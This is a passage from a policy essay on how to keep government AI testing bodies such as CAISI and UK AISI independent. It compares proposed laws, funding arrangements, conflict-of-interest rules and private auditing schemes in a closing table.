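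Compulsory access would help most when a developer wanted to punish a tester for a bad report by withholding access. It would also help testers check repairs, because the duty would apply again after a substantial modification, though companies might dispute whether a change to a model's safeguards was substantial. But it would not have prevented the publication halt, which officials imposed. The bill also gives access to an intelligence agency that may prefer to keep its findings secret. Congress could let CAISI test the same models and apply the publication duty to its part of the work.

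CAISI doesn't depend on developers for its budget, but they can save it money by letting it use their models for free. A company could then put pressure on CAISI by limiting that free use. A budget large enough to buy model use at commercial prices would remove this risk for released models. If Congress wanted the industry to pay, it could require every frontier developer to pay the Treasury a fee set by law, so no company could stop paying after a bad report.

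The government can also apply financial pressure. H.R. 9363 would require the Commerce Secretary to report the centre's budget to two congressional committees each year, after the president submits his budget. Lawmakers would learn how much the centre was due to get but not how much it had requested. The NTSB, which investigates accidents, has a better arrangement because it sends Congress a copy of its original budget request.

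Conflict-of-interest rules could be stricter and still allow hiring from the laboratories. They could require staff to sell their shares in AI companies, stay out of tests of a former employer's models for a year or two, and disclose any talks about a future job. Clear rules would have established whether Burns had done enough by giving up his Anthropic equity. If he had, the White House would have found it harder to cite his ties to the company as a reason to remove him.

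H.R. 9363 would let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts on salaries as high as the vice president's. Better pay could help it keep people who might otherwise return to a developer. But under the bill, the secretary would also make recommendations on temporary assignments from outside government, which might include people who expect to return to an AI company. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would sensibly require oversight and audits of temporary fellows.

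Conflict-of-interest rules should cover the officials who can overrule a testing body's scientists, as well as the scientists themselves. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The investigation does not prove that they did. But Nvidia sells chips to the companies whose models CAISI tests, so anyone with a financial interest in Nvidia may also have an interest in those tests. Officials with such a financial interest should have no say in whether the testing body publishes a report.

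### Britain's unwritten protection

UK AISI has published more freely than CAISI but has little more legal protection. No known act of Parliament defines its role. The technology secretary could in principle tell it to withhold a report, or narrow its remit again, as ministers did in 2025.

No minister is publicly known to have stopped one of the institute's reports. Part of its protection is political, since a government that promotes the institute as a world leader would be embarrassed to silence it. Transformer reports that the institute works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation, so other parts of government also have reasons to want its work to continue. These protections could weaken quickly under a prime minister who cared less about AI safety or wanted a trade deal with Washington.

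In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. A regulator with legal powers could obtain models that developers refused to share and act on UK AISI's findings. It would not necessarily protect the institute's independence, because ministers could still control what the institute published.

Merging the two bodies might also make developers less open with testers, who could then fine them. A bill could instead keep UK AISI separate, give it a duty to publish and make its head answer to Parliament, much as the UK Statistics Authority does. This would have changed little in Britain in 2026, but it would give the institute legal grounds to resist if a minister ever tried to stop a report.

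### More than one tester

If several bodies test the same model, officials or developers who want to hide a result have to influence all of them. An official who blocks a joint report also has to explain the decision to a foreign government, whose testers may already have the results. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out during the American halt, though nobody has shown that British involvement was the reason.

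A partnership between testing bodies protects their independence only if each can publish its own results when the other withdraws. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI share information and exchange staff with similar centres, except those in countries the law treats as foreign adversaries. The bill doesn't address what happens if one partner wants to publish and the other doesn't. A standing agreement could let either centre publish after 30 days, with the other's secrets removed. Britain might still withhold its results to avoid offending Washington or losing the cooperation of American developers.

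Private auditors would have weaker ties to ministers than a government body would, but closer ties to developers. The FRONTIER Act would require companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to retain a licensed auditor for continuous assessment. The auditor could see unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

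States have also taken up private auditing, in Illinois's SB 315 and two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. State requirements could help protect independence because a president who can silence a federal centre has less control over a state-required audit. But the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new auditing duties on developers to address catastrophic risk, and its official summary lists SB 315 among the laws it targets. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would let stronger state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

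Other arrangements are voluntary. Six companies agreed to hire external auditors when they signed the White House Accord in September, but AP reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. They may see training runs and internal discussions that a government tester never would, but they may also come to think like the colleagues they are supposed to judge.

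The main objection to the voluntary schemes is that a developer can limit an evaluator's access or end the arrangement, and is most likely to do so when the evaluator finds something damaging. Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the government's capacity and security clearances. Private testers can still be useful in such schemes if their contracts let them announce that access has ended and why, which would make an evaluator's silence easier to interpret.

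The FRONTIER Act addresses only part of the objection. A very large developer would have to have an auditor, but it would apparently still choose and pay its own, and might replace a strict one with a lenient one. The GAO would report each year on whether auditors were independent of the industry. PRIA, a website that summarises bills, says licences would come with conflict-of-interest rules, though the official summary doesn't mention any. Auditors' independence would be safer if the licensing official assigned them to companies and collected the audit fees.

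Even good private audits would not replace CAISI's missing reports. The FRONTIER Act requires companies to publish a redacted version of an annual audit, which checks whether they follow the law and their own safety plans. The Act's summary doesn't mention publishing the auditors' continuous assessments. A reader might learn that a company had followed its procedures but not how well its model could attack a network. An official appointed by the Commerce Secretary would license the auditors, so the administration would have some influence over them too.

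### The case against strong independence

An independent tester might know less than one controlled by a security agency. The NSA sees how foreign hackers work and which software flaws they use, and it may be reluctant to share this with a body it doesn't control. A test designed without such knowledge could miss the most dangerous uses of a model. This is a good reason for cleared staff and joint work with security agencies, but the Pentagon's weapons testers showed for decades that such cooperation doesn't require giving those agencies control of publication.

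Influence is harder to preserve, because a president may ignore an arm's-length body that criticises him in public. A clause in H.R. 9363 would help by giving the director a legal right to attend White House discussions. The director would then depend less on the president's favour, although attending wouldn't ensure that anyone there considers the director's advice.

The most fundamental objection is democratic, because voters can't remove a technical expert with a protected job as they can a president. The Supreme Court argued in *Trump v. Slaughter* that people need to know whom to blame when officials use power badly. It also warned that officials who escape the president's control often become more dependent on Congress. Members of Congress have their own uses for CAISI's findings, such as supporting the campaign to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

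This objection is strong against a tester that can keep a model off the market. Such a decision could cost a company billions of dollars and deprive the public of a useful product, so someone answerable to voters should make it. The objection is weaker if the tester can only report, because the decision stays with an official. If CAISI reported that a model's safeguards had failed, the Commerce Secretary could still decide that the benefits outweighed the risk and defend that choice in public, and the independent findings would help voters judge him.

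Experts can still abuse the power to report. They choose which dangers to test for, and a careless or biased report could damage a company before anyone corrected it. Many come from a few laboratories and may share the same assumptions. Experts should still be accountable to someone, even though Bednar cites evidence that the public doesn't see presidential control as improving accountability. They should publish their methods, let developers correct factual errors within a fixed time, and face regular outside reviews. Congress should set their budget and broad priorities, and the executive should remain free to reject their conclusions openly.

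### The proposals compared

The table compares the proposals by the four tests of independence. A dash means that the proposal makes no known difference.

| Proposal | Access to models | Choice of methods | Decision to publish | Control of head and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Developer must still agree | Director chooses, within duties set by Congress | Director decides, but companies must consent to release of their information | $20m a year authorised; no protection from dismissal |
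| Great American AI Act draft | Large developers must hire an auditor | — | — | $100m a year authorised; centre stays in Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors of the largest developers can see records at any time | Licensed auditors, under federal rules | Redacted annual audits | Developers pay auditors; a Commerce official licenses them |
| American AI Security Act | NSA can require access before release | NSA conducts the review | — | — |
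| Fixed term and removal only for cause | — | Director can order unwelcome tests with less fear | Director can release bad news with less fear | Protects the director if courts accept it |
| Legal duty to publish | — | Outsiders can criticise the methods | Summary due by a set date, with reasons for omissions | — |
| Budget for commercial access, and conflict-of-interest rules | Less need for developers' free access | Less influence from former employers | Officials with a financial interest stand aside | Congress sees the centre's original request |
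| Act of Parliament for UK AISI | Could provide a right of access | Could give the institute the choice | Could stop ministers from blocking reports | Could make the head answer to Parliament |
| Joint reports with foreign centres | One centre's access may help the other | Each team checks the other's work | Harder to block if either can publish alone | — |
| White House Accord and embedded evaluators | Developer can limit or end it | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Developer can dismiss the evaluator |
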